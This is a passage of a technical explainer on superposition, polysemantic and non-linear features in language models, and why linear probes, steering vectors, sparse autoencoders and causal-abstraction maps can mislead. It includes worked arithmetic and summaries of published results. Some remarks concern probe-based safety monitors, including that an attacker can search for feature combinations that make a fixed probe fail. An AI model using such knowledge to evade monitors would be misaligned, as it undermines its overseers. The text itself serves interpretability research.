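# Polysemanticity and non-linear features in language models, and why linear probes and steering vectors can mislead

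## Features, directions, probes and steering vectors

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. To make this prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. Two of their most common tools are linear probes and steering vectors. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a concept, such as whether a statement is true, from a weighted sum of the numbers. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the model's own numbers while it runs to change its behaviour. Both tools rely on the assumption that the model stores the concept as a single direction and that this direction represents only that concept. The assumption works well enough for many concepts but fails for others, and the failures matter most where developers want to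 use probes and steering to check or control a model's safety.

### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each token's vector separately. The vector for one token at one layer is called the activation, written h. It has d components, where d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

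*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the layers fit together. Each layer takes its input from the activation vector through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back, so the vector at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. This sum is called the residual stream. Rotating the whole space, and the weight matrices to match, would give a model with identical behaviour, so there is no reason to expect component 12 to mean anything by itself. That argument doesn't apply inside an MLP layer, where a non-linear function acts separately on each component, called a neuron. The residual stream also has limited room for the neurons' outputs. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension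 have already added their output.

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents in its activations, such as the text being in Arabic or a noun being plural. The term has no settled definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues offered three possible definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) and warned against committing to one too early. A direction is a vector u of length one, and its reading on an activation h is the dot product u·h.

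### The linear representation hypothesis

The claim that links features to directions is the linear representation hypothesis. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to track your tangent space*, write it as

h = Σ aⱼcⱼ, with aⱼ > 0 and cᵢ·cⱼ ≈ 0 for i ≠ j.

Each cⱼ is the direction of one concept, and aⱼ is its strength. Each sum includes only a few of the many possible concepts. In their example, the activation for "Paris" might include France, capital cities and art, but probably not baseball.

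In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguished two versions of the claim that features are directions. The weak form is that some or many features are single directions, and the strong form is that all or the vast majority are. Smith thought the weak form was well supported and the strong form was probably false, and wrote in a later review of the piece that "is wrong" would have made a better title than "could be wrong".

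Almost nothing could refute the weak form, because any feature found not to be a direction can be excluded from the "some". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, therefore want every such claim to name its model, layer, feature and dataset, so that an experiment can refute it. There is also an ambiguity between storage and retrieval. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, treat "the model embeds features linearly" and "a linear map can decode them" as separate claims, and the formula above covers only the first.

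The idea is older than today's models. In the 2010s researchers found that they could do a sort of arithmetic with the vectors for single words. If you subtract "man" from "king" and add "woman", the nearest word is "queen". The arithmetic was less reliable than its fame suggests. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a standard set of word vectors, scored 75% on one set of analogy questions and under 30% on a larger one. But linear probes later worked inside language models too, on properties as different as the sentiment of film reviews and the latitude of places, and so did steering. In the best-known case, researchers amplified a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's text increasingly turned to the bridge. Elhage and colleagues also argued that linear storage is the natural format for a network because most of its computation consists of linear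 maps. The number of new papers using the term rose from 11 in 2023 to 447 in 2025 by the survey's count, and many of them use the hypothesis to justify a linear method without testing it.

### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe computes the score

w·h + b,

where w is a vector of weights and b a constant. Researchers collect activations from examples with and without the concept and fit w and b so that the score comes out positive for examples with it and negative for the rest. Only movement along w changes the score. Whatever happens at right angles to w has no effect on it at all. A common measure of a probe's quality is AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one: 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means that the probe has the order perfectly reversed.

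Steering replaces the activation h with

h + αv

at a chosen layer while the model runs. The number α sets the strength. The vector v is usually a mean difference: the average activation on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it. The refusal direction, for instance, is the mean difference between harmful and harmless requests. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, explains the appeal. Steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), leaves the model's weights alone, and costs little to apply.

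After steering, the probe's score is w·h + b + α(w·v). If w and v are the same vector, the score rises by α‖v‖² whatever the starting activation, which is why people expect one vector to work for both probing and steering. But steering also shifts the reading along any other direction u by α(u·v), which is zero only if u is orthogonal to v. A mean difference also picks up whatever distinguishes the two sets of examples on average. If the harmful requests in the training set also happen to be longer, part of v may represent length.

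A good probe score also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Lee and colleagues separate the formation of a representation, which a probe can test, from its use by later layers, which takes an intervention to establish. A probe's score may track something that merely accompanied the named concept in the training examples, and a steering vector may not change that concept, or may change other things too. Success on examples like the training ones can't rule out these problems, so it is important to run out-of-distribution tests, which use data of a different kind from the data behind the probe or vector.

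Probes and mean differences need labelled examples of a concept that somebody has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds candidate directions without labels. It is a small network that turns an activation into m numbers, ReLU(Eh), where m is larger than d and ReLU sets negative values to zero. It then rebuilds the activation as D·ReLU(Eh). The m columns of the matrix D are a dictionary of directions. As Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, write it, training minimises

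‖h − D·ReLU(Eh)‖² + λ‖ReLU(Eh)‖₀.

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, and the other penalises the number of active entries, so that each activation is expressed as a sum of a few directions. In practice, researchers replace the count with a smoother substitute. They then name each entry by looking at the texts on which it is most active. The method assumes that activations are sums of directions, so a tidy dictionary is weak evidence that they are. In a later review, Smith considers SAEs useful for exploration and debugging, but not for finding the model's "ground truth" variables.

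### Polysemanticity and superposition

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. Researchers often observe this, and Elhage and colleagues report that neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models. Polysemanticity is often confused with superposition, which is a hypothesis that would explain it. Under this hypothesis, the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles.

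A layer with two neurons might store "the text is French" along (1, 1) and "the noun is plural" along (1, −1). The first neuron is polysemantic because it responds to both French and plurals. But the features are not in superposition, because the layer has as many dimensions as features. Their directions are perpendicular, so a 45-degree rotation recovers both features without error. If the layer also stored "the sentence is a question", no rotation would recover all three features without error, because a plane cannot contain three mutually perpendicular directions.

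What the crowding costs is visible in the reading of feature i along its own direction uᵢ:

uᵢ·h = aᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ aⱼ(uᵢ·uⱼ).

The sum on the right is interference, the change in one feature's reading caused by other features with overlapping directions. Two directions 80 degrees apart have a dot product of about 0.17, so a feature of strength 10 along one adds about 1.7 to the reading along the other. Networks can function despite this interference if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

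The formula doesn't require neurons. Superposition can also occur in the residual stream, in which case directions are polysemantic. For their small trained networks, Elhage and colleagues summed the squared overlaps of all other features with one feature's direction. A total of 1 or more means that some group of other features can activate the direction as strongly as its own feature does. A probe that matches a feature's direction exactly can therefore still give a high score because other features are active.

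Removing interference does not guarantee that each direction has one meaning. That is a separate assumption, which Smith calls the monosemanticity assumption. A model might use an interference-free direction for something internal, like the loop counter in a program, that corresponds to nothing in the text. A direction's role might also depend on context. In small Pythia models (a family of open research models), Smith found SAE directions that, within one grammatical circuit, seemed to represent whether a noun was singular or plural. Many of these directions seemed to have a narrower role in the texts that activated them most.

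### Three meanings of "non-linear"

The phrase "non-linear feature" covers claims of very different severity for probes and steering.

In the mildest case, a feature fills a flat subspace of several dimensions. *MAxBench* (2026) gives the general form of such a subspace as all points Lq + b, where the columns of L are k perpendicular directions, q holds the k coordinates and b is an offset. Engels and colleagues mean this kind of feature in their title. They accept in a footnote that their features are linear, in that each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, but the subspace has more than one dimension. Since any two directions together span a plane, they count a multi-dimensional feature as irreducible only if no rotation and shift splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude fail this condition because they can vary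 independently, and breed of dog fails it if each breed has its own direction.

Chris Olah argued in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that this kind of non-linearity is fairly harmless. He distinguished two claims that the original hypothesis had combined: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly, meaning that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. He considered the second claim much more fundamental. If it holds, any single value of a multi-dimensional feature still has a direction, so a probe for "Monday" can work even if representing "day of the week" requires a plane.

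A feature may instead lie on a representation manifold, a curve or surface in activation space that contains the values of one concept. The standard example is the days of the week, which lie roughly on a circle in some models. The circle lies in a flat plane, so the days are non-linear in both the flat and the curved sense. The curve matters for steering because the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, so adding a single vector cannot shift every day to the next. Mackey and colleagues allow for such shapes by adding points on curved pieces to the sum of directions. They call the result the weak linear representation hypothesis, which is different from Smith's weak form.

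Researchers still dispute whether curves count against one-dimensional features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) argues that they do not, because the geometric structure can also be recovered from the strengths of one-dimensional SAE features, such as twelve related to months, without using their directions. That is a fair point, but the disagreement may only be about which description to choose. Olah had already granted that a collection of one-dimensional features can probably describe any multi-dimensional one, and suggested using continuity to decide between the two descriptions. For example, if a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, the circle of weekdays represents more than seven separate labels.

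In the most serious sense of "non-linear", no linear readout can recover the feature. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) found a clear case in small recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one token at a time and keeps a single state vector. The networks were trained to repeat up to nine random tokens. The smallest ones gave each token the same direction wherever it appeared in the list and marked its position by magnitude, so only the token with the largest magnitude was readable until the network had output it and removed it. Neither linear probes nor an MLP probe could decode the list. The result refutes the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis as a universal law of neural networks. It is little evidence about transformers, which the study did not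 test, and the larger recurrent networks used ordinary linear subspaces.

Evidence from language models is more tentative. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tried to recover answers from intermediate activations in 72 combinations of model and task. A linear decoder worked in 62 of them, only a small non-linear network worked in five, and no decoder worked in the other five, although steering still did. The linear decoders reused the model's own output map and at most rescaled and shifted each component, so a freshly trained linear probe might have worked in the five cases that needed a non-linear network.

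The usual test for this last sense is to train a linear and a non-linear probe on the same activations and check whether the non-linear one scores higher, as *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) does for spatial relations. A low linear score can also result from the choice of labels. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg probed a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Lee and colleagues report that linear probes for black against white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, which looks like a non-linear representation. When the researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, linear probes reached 99%.

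## Theory: why features share directions and what a straight line can miss

A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. A model with 4,096 components per activation could therefore give perpendicular directions to at most 4,096 features, far fewer than the number of things a text can be about. Far more features fit if their directions can overlap slightly, and much of the theory of superposition is about the interference this overlap causes. Other results concern concepts that a single direction cannot capture, however many dimensions the space has.

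### How many directions fit

Random choice is enough to find many nearly perpendicular directions. Garg and colleagues use a standard version of this argument, in which a coin flip sets each component of each direction to 1/√d or −1/√d. The dot product of two such directions is the average of d random signs. It is usually close to zero, and the chance that its size exceeds a tolerance μ is at most

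2·exp(−dμ²/2).

Summing this chance over all pairs shows that roughly exp(dμ²/4) directions can coexist with every overlap below μ. With d = 4,096 and μ = 0.1, this gives about 28,000 directions, each within six degrees of perpendicular to all the others. With μ = 0.2, the number is more than 10¹⁷.

The overlap can't shrink to nothing, though. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the classical limit, known as the Welch bound. Among m unit vectors in d dimensions, with m greater than d, some pair has a dot product whose size is at least

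√((m − d) / (d(m − 1))).

For 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, this is about 0.014. A single overlap of that size does little harm, but many can add up when several features are active together.

The smallest case has three features, A, B and C, in a plane. The Welch bound is 0.5, and three unit vectors 120 degrees apart reach it, since each pair has a dot product of −0.5. Adding one unit of A raises the reading of A by 1 and lowers the readings of B and C by 0.5 each. If B was already active at strength 1, its reading falls to 0.5 even though B itself has not changed. Adding a steering vector for A lowers the readings of B and C in the same way.

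How much this matters depends on the decoder, the rule that turns an activation back into feature strengths. Suppose strengths are never negative. If only A is active, the readings of B and C are negative, and a decoder that sets negative readings to zero recovers all three strengths exactly. If A and B are both active at strength 1, both readings are 0.5. If all three are equally active, the vectors cancel and the activation is zero, as it is when no feature is active. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder can separate those two cases.

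Their other small example puts two features in one dimension, pointing in opposite directions, so that the activation is the first feature's strength minus the second's. Each feature is either 0 or 1, independently of the other. The best linear estimate of either feature explains half of its variance, no matter how rarely the features are active. The decoder with the zero cut-off explains 99% if each feature is active 1% of the time, because it fails only when both are active at once. A linear estimate can therefore be poor even when a very simple non-linear rule recovers the feature almost perfectly.

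### Storing a feature and reading it back

Garg and colleagues generalize this contrast by asking how many dimensions a layer needs for some decoder to recover m linearly stored features, and how many it needs for linear probes to recover them. Each probe's output must be within ε of its feature's true strength for every combination of at most k active features with strengths between −1 and 1.

| Decoder | Dimensions, up to constant factors |
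|---|---|
| One fixed linear probe per feature | k² log m are enough; (k²/log k)·log(m/k) are necessary |
| Non-linear sparse decoding | k log(m/k) are enough |

The non-linear result comes from compressed sensing, the study of recovering a signal with few active parts from a small number of measurements. Its decoder picks the set of feature strengths with the smallest total size among all those that would produce the observed activation. Unlike a fixed probe, this decoder adapts to each input.

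In both rows, the number of dimensions needed grows only logarithmically with the number of features, so a layer can store exponentially many features that linear probes can still read. It grows much faster with the number of features active at once. In the random construction above, reading a million features to within 0.5 takes about 22,000 dimensions if up to ten are active at once. Squaring the number of features to a trillion doubles this to 44,000, while doubling the number active to twenty, with a million features, quadruples it to 88,000.

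The lower bound shows that no arrangement of directions and probes can avoid the near-quadratic growth, even though this construction is wasteful. The proof starts from the table of dot products between every probe and every feature direction. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank is at most d. A theorem of Noga Alon's implies that such a low-rank table must have a sizeable entry off the diagonal. Garg and colleagues apply the theorem to every large subset of features, which shows that each subset contains an interfering pair. A result from graph theory then shows that some probe must respond to at least 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so activating those k features together pushes the probe's reading past the permitted error even though its own feature is absent.

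Thresholds don't help much either. The same lower bound holds if the features are binary and each probe only has to classify them as on or off, and it still holds if the probe passes its score through a ReLU. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, concludes that a standard sparse autoencoder (SAE) faces roughly the same limits as a linear probe, because it computes its entries with one linear map and a simple cut-off. A transformer has many layers and can in principle decode iteratively, so it could use features that a standard SAE cannot read.

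Linear probes can do far worse than non-linear decoding in simulations where the true features are known. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), linear probes trained on the true feature values scored below 0.1 out of 1 at recovering the features when there were 10,000 of them. Sparse decoding scored at least 0.83, even on data unlike the training data, but it was given the true feature directions. SAEs had to learn the directions and got them substantially wrong, and better decoding with the learned directions didn't help. Nobody knows the true features of an actual language model, so the advantage of non-linear decoding is so far mostly theoretical.

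The k² requirement is also a worst-case figure, because it covers every possible combination of active features. Vompa uses a weaker requirement, in which the combination is fixed in advance, the directions are random, and the readings only need to be accurate with high probability. Interfering terms then tend to cancel instead of all adding up, so about k log m dimensions are enough. For a million features, ten of them active, an error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's condition without noise gives about 1,500 dimensions, compared with 22,000 for the worst-case construction.

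This is probably closer to what happens when a probe runs on ordinary text, though a trained network's directions aren't random. It is less reassuring for safety monitoring, because once the directions are fixed, the monitor may still fail on some combinations, and an attacker can search for them.

### What the bounds leave open about geometry

Features can be readable without having nearly perpendicular directions, but one feature's probe must have a small dot product with another feature's direction.

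A perfect probe can be a poor steering vector, even when the features are one-dimensional and linear. Suppose a model stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), so the two directions have a dot product of 0.6. The probe (1, −0.75) reads cat perfectly, because its dot product is 1 with the cat direction and 0 with the happy direction. The matching probe for happy is (0, 1.25). But the cat probe points 37 degrees away from the cat direction, and adding it to the activation as a steering vector raises the cat reading by 1.56 and lowers the happy reading by 0.94.

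Garg and colleagues construct an extreme example from nearly perpendicular unit vectors cᵢ, one for each feature, and two more unit vectors, a* and b*, that are nearly perpendicular to them and to each other. They store each feature along cᵢ + 3a* and read it with the probe cᵢ + 3b*. The storage directions of any two features then have a cosine of about 0.9, and each feature's probe is almost perpendicular to its storage direction, with a cosine of about 0.1. With enough dimensions, every feature is still readable. A high cosine between two concept vectors is therefore weak evidence that a model confuses the concepts.

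This arrangement requires longer vectors and more dimensions. If the storage and probe vectors all have lengths close to 1 and the permitted error is small, each probe lines up with its own feature's direction and different features are nearly perpendicular, as in the familiar picture. The theorem doesn't establish which case a trained model is in.

### Seven days on a circle

So far every feature has had one direction. The seven days of the week can instead be represented as evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, about 51.4 degrees apart, with Monday at (1, 0). Real models have rougher versions of this circle, but the ideal one makes the arithmetic easy.

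A probe that points at Thursday outputs 1 for Thursday, 0.62 for Wednesday and Friday, −0.22 for Tuesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Monday and Sunday. A threshold of 0.8 identifies Thursday without error, and the same method works for the other six days. All seven probes would be perfectly accurate even though the days share a single two-dimensional feature, so perfect probe accuracy doesn't show that a feature is one-dimensional.

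The probe works because a straight line can separate any one point on a circle from the others. But the margin for noise shrinks as the points get closer together. If the circle held the sixty minutes of an hour, the probe for one minute would read 1 on that minute and 0.995 on its neighbours.

Steering fails sooner, even with a vector that seems right. The mean difference for Thursday, which is the Thursday point minus the average of the other six days, points exactly at Thursday. The table shows what happens to a Monday activation after adding one or two units in that direction.

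| Activation | Monday reading | Tuesday reading | Wednesday reading | Thursday reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| Monday + 1 unit of Thursday | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Monday + 2 units of Thursday | −0.80 | 0.18 | 1.02 | 1.10 |

One unit moves the activation to a point midway in angle between Tuesday and Wednesday, at a distance of only 0.45 from the centre. All seven readings are below the 0.8 threshold, so no probe detects any day. Two units push both the Thursday and Wednesday readings past the threshold, to values higher than any real day produces. A researcher who checked only the Thursday probe would wrongly conclude that the steering had worked.

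Adding the difference between the Thursday and Monday points to Monday gives exactly Thursday. The straight path between them passes within 0.22 of the centre, where the activation barely represents any day, so adding half the vector erases the day instead of producing one in between. The vector also works only from Monday. If it represented "three days later", adding it to Tuesday would give Friday, but the result is closest in angle to Thursday and lies 1.76 from the centre. Rotating the plane by three-sevenths of a turn would move every day forward by three.

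### A concept with no direction

A straight line divides the circle of days into two arcs, so a linear probe can pick out the weekend but not "Monday, Wednesday or Friday". The simplest concept that a straight line can't separate is exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds.

Suppose a model stores "the claim is true" and "the reply agrees with the claim" along perpendicular directions, each with strength 0 or 1. The reply is false when exactly one of these is true, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and correct at (0, 0) and (1, 1). For a linear probe with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b, the scores at the two false-reply points add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the scores at the two correct-reply points. A probe that gave false replies positive scores and correct replies negative scores would make the first sum positive and the second negative, which is impossible because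 the sums are equal.

If the four cases are equally common, every choice of weights gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A well-placed threshold can still label three of the four cases correctly, so a probe can have 75% accuracy with an AUROC no better than guessing. Both groups average (0.5, 0.5), so the mean-difference steering vector is zero.

The Othello result has a similar structure, since a piece's colour depends on both whose piece it is and whose turn it is. XOR becomes linear if the model also stores a third feature that is active only when both conditions hold, because a XOR b = a + b − 2ab. So whether a linear probe can find the concept depends on what the model has computed by that layer.

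### When the decoder does the work

A small non-linear network can easily decode XOR. But an unrestricted decoder can recover a concept from any model that always produces different activations for different texts, because it can identify the text from the activation and then compute the concept itself.

Intervention was supposed to avoid this problem by testing what the model uses. In causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm with an intermediate variable. They run the model on two inputs, copy the part of the activation that supposedly holds the variable from one run to the other, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. To locate the variable, they train an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites the activation in new coordinates. They swap one or more of these coordinates between the runs, then invert the map to recover an activation. Restricting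 the map to rotations amounts to assuming that the model stores the variable linearly.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for the task can be matched perfectly to any network under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
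- At every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each variable its own, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild for language models, although the proof treats activations as exact real numbers, which computers only approximate. The proof constructs a map in which every coordinate identifies the whole input. After a swap, the mixed coordinates still determine the algorithm's answer, and the inverse map sends them to an activation that makes the network produce that answer. In effect, the map is an enormous lookup table that runs the algorithm in place of the network.

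Trained maps came close to this in practice. The test sentences introduced two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and broke off after "Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one variable for the order of the names. Non-linear maps matched it perfectly to Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With linear maps, the match improved during training roughly in step with the model's ability at the task, though it sometimes exceeded that ability.

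Linear maps miss concepts like XOR, but unrestricted maps can make almost any explanation pass. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be, and they recommend linear maps only where there is reason to think the feature is linear.

### Restricting the map

Even requiring a map to be linear gives less protection against misleading results than it seems to. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proves that an invertible linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and one that changes the output. A rotation can do the same under stricter conditions.

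A model could have two coordinates, one that records a subject's gender as −1 or +1 and has no effect on anything, and another that makes the verb singular at −0.5 and plural at +0.5. "The man" sits at (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" at (+1, −0.5). If a researcher swaps the component along the diagonal (1, 1) from "the woman" into "the man", the activation moves to (0, +0.5) and the verb becomes plural. The test wrongly suggests that gender controls verb number in this model.

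The team trained maps to find such links in Pythia-1b, using a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates. In a less artificial case, they studied Llama-3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. They used their map to find two dimensions that seemed to hold the "carry the one" variable, since swapping values there changed the tens digit as predicted. But accuracy was still 98.8% after they removed both dimensions, about the same as after removing two random ones. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this result isn't conclusive, but it is strong evidence that the model adds without using those two dimensions.

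Three other restrictions target the lookup table more directly and reduce the problem, but don't remove it. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists them: building each high-level variable from its own separate set of low-level ones, penalising maps that ignore real causal influences, and intervening on several variables at once.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the theorem but changes what counts as a good explanation. On this view, a contrived map may show that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, but the explanation has little value unless it predicts behaviour on new inputs. For example, someone who has really learned to judge whether two shapes or two faces match should also be able to judge whether two arrows match. The 2025 experiments by Sutter and colleagues support this standard.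 Their maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on sentences with names absent from training. A lookup table would behave the same way, so testing a map on a new kind of data is a better check than only limiting its complexity.

### From theorems to real models

These results don't establish how large the effects are in a working language model, because that depends on factors that have to be measured. The bounds depend on how many features are active at once, how their directions overlap and which features occur together. The weekday arithmetic depends on how round the circle is and whether later layers respond to it.

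*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* assumes the linear representation hypothesis and predicts from it that larger SAEs should keep the most common features that smaller ones find. In two large text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 entries had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 entries. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their features, while a standard method without sparsity usually found no shared features. This is good evidence that many directions aren't just accidents of SAE training. It doesn't measure how much those directions interfere with one another's readings, or how much of the activation lies on curves that the SAE has split into pieces.

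## Small networks with known features

In a small network trained on artificial data, researchers can check directly whether a probe or an SAE has found the true features, which isn't possible in an actual language model. They choose the features, set how often each is active, record its value for every input, and compare a method's output with that record. But they also choose the task, so the results show what training can produce, not how often it does so in a large model.

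The usual score for SAEs, described in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), counts a true direction as recovered if its cosine similarity with the best-matching dictionary entry exceeds a threshold. Researchers can also compare feature values. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) found that SAEs mostly recovered the original values, at least for features that the small networks had stored.

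### The 2022 toy model

Much of this work builds on a network that Elhage and colleagues trained to compress a list of features and rebuild it. Each input x contains the strengths of n features. A feature is zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network turns x into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then reconstructs it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

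Column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i. The same matrix reads the features back, so the network reads each feature along its own direction, adds a constant, and sets negative results to zero. Training minimises

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Without the ReLU, the loss behaves roughly like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)².

Storing another feature reduces the left-hand sum, but any overlap with the others increases the right-hand one. In a linear network this trade is never worthwhile, so training keeps the m most important features and drops the rest. When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes negative interference, and a negative b can remove small positive interference too. Sparsity matters because it makes features less likely to be active together. With five features that are each active 5% of the time, about 90% of the inputs with any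 active feature have exactly one.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and did not represent the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90%, it represented all five as a pentagon.

The pentagon gives imperfect readings. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so each feature adds to its neighbours' readings. Vectors of length 1.2 with b = −0.45 would reproduce a lone feature of strength 1 as 0.99 and set its neighbours' readings to zero, but a feature of strength 0.5 would come out as only 0.27. Shi and colleagues describe this shrinking of real values as the general drawback of filtering out interference.

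Larger networks formed regular shapes as well. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues measured each feature's share of a dimension as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length one. A feature with its own dimension scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores 1/2. The scores clustered at such fractions, including 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles and 2/5 for pentagons. The shapes occupied perpendicular subspaces, so a feature interfered only with the others in its own shape. The team suspected that this geometry was "too elegant to be true" and at least partly peculiar to the toy model.

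Another of their networks computed the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. At intermediate sparsity, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for several others. Such a neuron's strongest activations nearly all come from its main feature, while its weaker ones come from a mixture of features. Researchers who name a neuron or an SAE entry from its top examples can therefore miss the polysemanticity.

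The 2022 study also tested features with simple correlations. Features that always appeared together got perpendicular directions if there was room, and neighbouring directions if there wasn't. With even less room, the network merged them into one direction, so no probe can separate them. Features that never appeared together tended to point in opposite directions.

In one network, two sets of ten features shared ten dimensions. The features' directions were nearly perpendicular within each set but overlapped between the sets. A probe built and tested on inputs from one set would look free of interference but respond to the wrong features on inputs from the other. Elhage and colleagues warned that order within subsets of features isn't enough for safety claims, which have to hold on all kinds of input.

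### When interference helps

Real text has much richer correlations than these sets. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) uses the 2022 network without the importance weights and replaces its artificial data with Wikipedia text. In this set-up, called Bag-of-Words Superposition, each feature records whether one of 10,000 common words appears in a passage of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The features are still known exactly, but their correlations come from real writing.

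A passage that mentions December is more likely to mention Christmas, so what "December" adds to the reading of "Christmas" carries some evidence, although the 2022 account treats it all as noise. In one trained network, "Christmas" on its own produced a reading of only about 0.2, when the correct value was 1. Other words improved the reading in 81% of the validation passages that contained "Christmas". The ReLU and a negative constant suppressed false positives in passages that mentioned December but not Christmas.

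"Beatles" depended on its context even more. The network barely reconstructed the word when it appeared alone, but in real passages the reconstruction explained more than half of the variance. If a language model stores words this way, a probe along the "Beatles" direction partly measures whether the rest of the text is about the band. The probe could do well on ordinary text and fail on text where the usual associations don't hold.

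The mathematics is simplest without the ReLU. Suppose the data vary in no more than m dimensions, and subtract each feature's average. The best linear network then reconstructs everything perfectly, and the interference on feature i is exactly

(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ,

where wᵢ is its direction and fᵢ its value. The other features supply just what the feature's own short vector leaves out. The squared lengths of all the vectors add up to only m, while filtering out interference needs a length of about 1 for every feature. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, that is 200 against 10,000. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights in training, therefore favours using the correlations.

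With 200 dimensions, verbs, personal names and sports terms formed separate clusters that nobody had designed. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when the team added weight decay. Even words that the network reconstructed poorly were in sensible clusters, so a word's meaningful position doesn't show that a model has stored it accurately.

The months formed a circle because January appears with February and December more often than with August. But each month was a separate yes-or-no feature with its own direction, and a linear decoder explained 98% of the variance in the months. So a circle in a plot is not enough to show that a model has a multi-dimensional feature.

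Most words in the 800-dimensional network were less readable. Prieto and colleagues set a threshold of half the variance and classed 522 frequent words as linearly readable despite overlap, and 4,073 as readable only with a non-linear decoder. The other 5,405 were in neither group.

Circles can also form without any correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained one network to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to zero after 112, and another to give the compass direction between US cities. The first represented sines and cosines, which form circles, and the second represented map coordinates. With only the dimensions for these values, accuracy was still 94% on addition and 93% on directions. Without them, it fell to 3% and 22%. The networks use these shapes to calculate, and scaling one coordinate gives a different, possibly impossible value instead of "more" of the same concept.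 To tell the two kinds of circle apart, the team suggests checking whether the features occur together in the data.

They also found clusters and a circle of months in a two-layer transformer, but they had trained it to list the words that had already appeared. That is close to the original word-list task, so the result is weak evidence about models that predict the next token.

### Positions stored by size

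Each feature still has a direction in all these networks, but not in the small recurrent networks of Csordás and colleagues, which learned to repeat lists of up to nine tokens. Their state had only 48 or 64 dimensions, and a separate direction for each of 30 tokens in each of nine positions would have required 270 dimensions. Instead, the networks added less of each successive token to the state. The team called this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

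Suppose each token enters at a tenth of the strength of the one before. The list B, D, A then becomes

h = e_B + 0.1e_D + 0.01e_A,

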